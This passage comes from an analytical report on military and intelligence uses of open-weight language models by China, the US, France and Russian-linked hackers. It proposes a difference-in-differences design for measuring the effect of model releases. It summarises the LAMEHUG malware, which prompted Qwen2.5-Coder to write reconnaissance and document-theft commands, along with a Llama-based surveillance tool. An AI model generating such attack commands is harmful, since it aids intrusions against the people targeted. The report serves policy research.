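The evidence on hacking is thinner. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a *cyber range*, a practice network for training hackers, that would connect to DeepSeek and support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a notice dated 10 July that uses the same words and comes from the House committees' joint report on Chinese models. The two notices may concern the same project, so they should not be counted as independent evidence. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

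The PLA's interest has since spread to other models. IANS reports that in January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA has also explored running Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on isolated networks to write software and operate agents.

### How much of this is in service?

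China's military and defense industry probably make some use of open-weight models, mostly for office and research work. Cheung and Lau report that pilot projects have begun but call adoption "nascent". A senior engineer who helped develop two of China's fighter jets said publicly that his team was using DeepSeek. TRS, a contractor, claims to have supplied an intelligence model to two PLA universities, and its product uses DeepSeek. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have a reason to exaggerate.

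The most eye-catching example is the P60, a vehicle that Norinco unveiled in February 2025. It drives itself at 50 kilometres an hour on combat-support missions and is supposedly "powered by DeepSeek". Reuters could not establish whether all the products it reviewed had been built. There is also no public explanation of what a language model does on the P60, and steering a vehicle normally takes other kinds of AI.

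Some technical claims in the Chinese papers are hard to believe. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify this, and speed doesn't measure the quality of the assessments. Another paper, which Cheung and Lau cite, suggests that DeepSeek is small enough to run on drones. The full V3 and R1 models have 671 billion parameters and need over 300 gigabytes of memory even in a compressed 4-bit format, so only much smaller and weaker versions would fit.

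Other PLA specialists are more sceptical. Experts at an artillery and air defence academy warned that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

### Did China need the weights to be public?

The PLA could almost certainly have obtained DeepSeek's model even if the company had never published it, because the Chinese government has enough access to its AI companies to ask for a private copy. A Pentagon report quoted by DefenseScoop (2025) describes "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces. The House committees also found that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, several times. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company.

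Publishing the weights may still have sped up adoption, because any contractor could download DeepSeek and bid for military work without first negotiating with the company. Cheung and Lau found that private firms, not state-owned ones, won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools.

Closed American models have also been useful to the PLA. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which show researchers distilling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), this gave them small, specialised models that could run locally. The researchers still needed a model to train, and a small open-weight model is the obvious choice, so closed and open-weight models may be most useful together.

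### The United States and its allies

American forces mostly use closed models. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes a Pentagon website that offers ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for unclassified work. Anthropic's Claude, another closed model, was running on classified networks as part of Maven, a toolkit from the software company Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). So a military can use a closed model for secret work if the developer agrees to install it on a secure network.

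A state that relies on a company's models is vulnerable if the company becomes unwilling to supply them on the state's terms. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight other firms for its classified networks. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that relying on any one partner was irresponsible and called the use of open models "a new effort". *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes one of the eight, Reflection, as a start-up making open models. Another was Nvidia, whose agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, according to TechSpot.

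This looks like a smaller version of the reaction to the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models. But the announcement gave no deployment date, so it is evidence of approval, not of use. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* likewise announces that Palantir will run Nemotron for American agencies on networks not connected to the internet, but it does not show what the agencies do with it.

Meta has moved from forbidding military use to encouraging it among friendly governments. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) extends permission, already given to the United States and its closest intelligence partners, to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the EU's institutions. It also mentions a US Army pilot that combines Llama with virtual reality. Elsewhere, Meta (2025) says that Llama helped engineers develop capabilities faster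 in fields where they had little expertise. If true, such help would matter for weapons work, but Meta has an interest in making the claim.

The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the ministry signed an agreement with Mistral in January 2026, under which the company will fine-tune models on defence data and install them on French servers. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models and sells others, and the announcement doesn't specify which kind the ministry will use. The agreement also covers the Atomic Energy Commission, whose military division designs France's nuclear warheads. France has had nuclear weapons since 1960, and nothing suggests that the commission uses Mistral's models to design them.

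States may be using open models much more than these announcements suggest. In 2024 CSIS urged the Pentagon to start collecting data on where its systems use them. One good reason it gave for a military to choose open models is that several contractors can compete to maintain a system if they all have the weights. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) notes that the military and its contractors are strongly interested in OpenAI's open models and value being able to customise them and run them offline.

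### Hackers and spies

The clearest case of a state-linked group using an open model in a real attack comes from Ukraine. In July 2025 the country's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. Once on a computer, the malware prompted Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands, then ran them to gather information about the machine and copy documents. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments say belongs to Russian military intelligence.

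The model added little. A competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance, although generating them afresh may make the malware harder for security software to recognise. The attackers also used an online service from Hugging Face instead of running the weights themselves, so Hugging Face could have cut them off, as the provider of a closed model could.

A second case involves surveillance. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. The operators claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services, but OpenAI could not confirm that any service received them. The tool appeared to run on Llama, an open-weight model. OpenAI noticed this only because the operators had also used ChatGPT, which is closed.

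Most other public cases of state-linked hacking with AI involve closed models, including the Chinese espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. This is partly because closed models have been better, and partly because only their developers can monitor users and report what they find. A count of known cases would therefore understate the importance of open models.

| Case | Model | Purpose | How far it got | Would a closed model have served? |
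| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatBIT, 2024 | Llama | Intelligence questions | Tested | Yes, for public material |
| AVIC and Norinco research, 2024 | Llama 2 | Radar jamming, simulated troops | Studied or simulated | Probably |
| PLA purchasing, 2024–26 | DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM | Analysis, drones, cyber training | Mostly tenders, some pilots | Yes, if a Chinese firm supplied a private copy |
| US classified networks, 2026 | Nemotron, Reflection's models | Agents, data analysis | Approved | Yes, if the developer accepts the use |
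| French forces, 2026 | Mistral (possibly open) | General defence work | Agreement signed | Yes, on French servers |
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Writing commands for malware | Used in a live attack | Yes, but its provider might have noticed |
| Protest monitoring, 2025 | Llama (apparently) | Surveillance | Unclear | Probably, with a risk of a ban |

### A tool sooner, a new programme, or a success?

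Of the three claims, only *a state getting a tool sooner* has real support. DeepSeek appeared in PLA documents within weeks of R1's release, which is very fast for military purchasing. It is less clear how much sooner the PLA got something useful. IANS reports that the PLA had already asked for Zhipu's GLM models in October 2024. Even Llama had substitutes early on. According to Haver, the Chinese defence contractor DataExa said in October 2023 that its platform for building military models included ChatGLM and BLOOM (both open) as well as Llama. Withholding any one of these models would probably have delayed the PLA by months at most.

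None of these state programmes started because of a model release. China's government had made AI a military priority by 2019, and APT28 was breaking into networks long before language models existed. ChatBIT might not have existed without Llama, but it was a small research project within intelligence work that the PLA was already doing.

There is also no known case of a state programme that succeeded because of a release. LAMEHUG ran on real computers, but there is no evidence that the model got the attackers anything they would otherwise have missed. No public case connects an open-weight model to a state's biological, chemical or nuclear weapons work.

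The documented uses are nearly all in intelligence, surveillance, command and hacking. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) criticized policy debates for focusing on hypothetical help with biological and nuclear weapons and neglecting how armed forces were actually using AI, especially to find targets. Evidence since then supports the paper's account of what armed forces use AI for, but it doesn't show that the rarer uses are less dangerous.

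### What secrecy could hide

Most of the public evidence is about China and the United States, which have many ways to get good models. There is very little about Iran, North Korea and other sanctioned states, which matter more to this question because they have fewer alternatives. Those states don't publish thousands of military tenders, and even China is unlikely to list its most sensitive projects on a public purchasing site. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee has a classified annex, so American officials know at least something that the public doesn't.

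The absence of known cases is more reassuring if a case would probably have become public. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that some state has started a programme because of a release. If such a programme had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, finding none lowers the analyst's estimate to about 5%. If it had only a 10% chance, the estimate falls only to about 18%. The second assumption is closer to the truth for a secret weapons programme. South Africa, for example, built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and did not admit it until 1993.

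### Why nobody can simply repeat the nuclear studies

Fuhrmann could compare a state that had signed many nuclear agreements with one that had signed few in the same year. After January 2025 there was no state without access to R1. In a statistical model this shows up as

outcome = state's usual level + level common to all states that year + *β* × release

where *β* is the effect of the release. Because "release" has the same value for every state in a given year, the model can't separate it from the level common to all states that year. Anything else that happened in 2025, such as a new American president or a better closed model, would fit the data equally well. Adding more countries doesn't help.

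It is also harder to tell when a state has started an offensive AI programme than a nuclear one. Historians can usually date a nuclear programme from its plants, purchases and eventually archives, whereas a state can start an offensive AI programme by reassigning staff and chips it already has.

### A study that might work

Although every state can download a model, they can't all make equal use of it. A researcher could therefore ask whether military AI activity rises more after a major release in states with many chips than in states with few:

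outcome = state's usual level + level common to all states that quarter + *β* × (state's compute × strength of best open model)

Now *β* measures how much more the outcome rises in states that can exploit the weights. The researcher should use each state's compute at the end of 2024, before R1, because a release may lead governments to buy chips. A benchmark index, which jumps at releases such as R1 and Kimi K3, could measure the strength of the best open model. The statistical model also needs a matching term for the best closed model, since open and closed models improve at nearly the same time.

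Each of the three claims needs its own outcome measure.

| Claim | What to count | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool sooner | Military contracts for work that language models can do | Many states publish few contracts |
| Programme started | New units, budgets or legal powers for offensive cyber or military AI | Governments may plan for years before announcing anything |
| Programme succeeded | Attacks attributed to the state, graded by difficulty | The best attackers are the hardest to catch |

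Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average high-compute state signs 20 such contracts in the year before a release and 32 in the year after, while the average low-compute state goes from 5 to 9. The first group gained 12 and the second 4, so the estimated effect is 8 contracts. If the release also caused the 4 extra contracts in the low-compute states, the true effect on the high-compute group was 12, and the estimate is a third too low. In percentage terms the result reverses, because the low-compute states grew by 80% and the high-compute states by 60%. The researcher would therefore have to choose between counts and percentages before seeing the data.

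The most serious problem with this method is that states with many chips differ from other states in other ways. They are richer, and some bought the chips because they already had military plans. If their activity was rising faster before the release, the method would count that earlier trend as an effect of the release. Several years of earlier data would reveal this, but only for activity that left a public trace.

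Sanctions offer a further check, because states that can't legally buy the best closed models should respond more strongly to open releases than states with similar compute that can. But very few sanctioned states have many chips, and smuggled or rented chips would put some of them in the wrong group.

A release can also change the words people use, so counting model names would exaggerate its effect. A unit that asked for a "large model" in 2024 might ask for "DeepSeek" in 2025 and want the same thing. Coders should classify what each contract is for, with the names and dates hidden. The release could also wrongly look harmless if a low-compute state starts a programme because a neighbour with more chips has become more threatening, since this would shrink the gap between the groups.

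A study of this kind could not reliably detect a change in the rarest outcomes, such as new nuclear or biological weapons programmes. If states start these programmes at about 0.3% a year, the rate for nuclear programmes, 150 states would start around two in five years. A researcher would need to see at least six to rule out chance by the usual standard. Even if open releases doubled the rate, there would be six or more only about 30% of the time. The study would be more useful for cyber operations and ordinary military AI, where events are common enough to count.

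A smaller version is possible now, within China alone. CSET has collected 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek became popular. Extending the data to 2026 would let researchers compare tasks that language models do well, such as translation and coding, with other AI work, such as processing sonar signals. If spending jumped after each release for the first group but not the second, this would be decent evidence that releases speed up adoption. It would not show whether the PLA could have got the same models privately.
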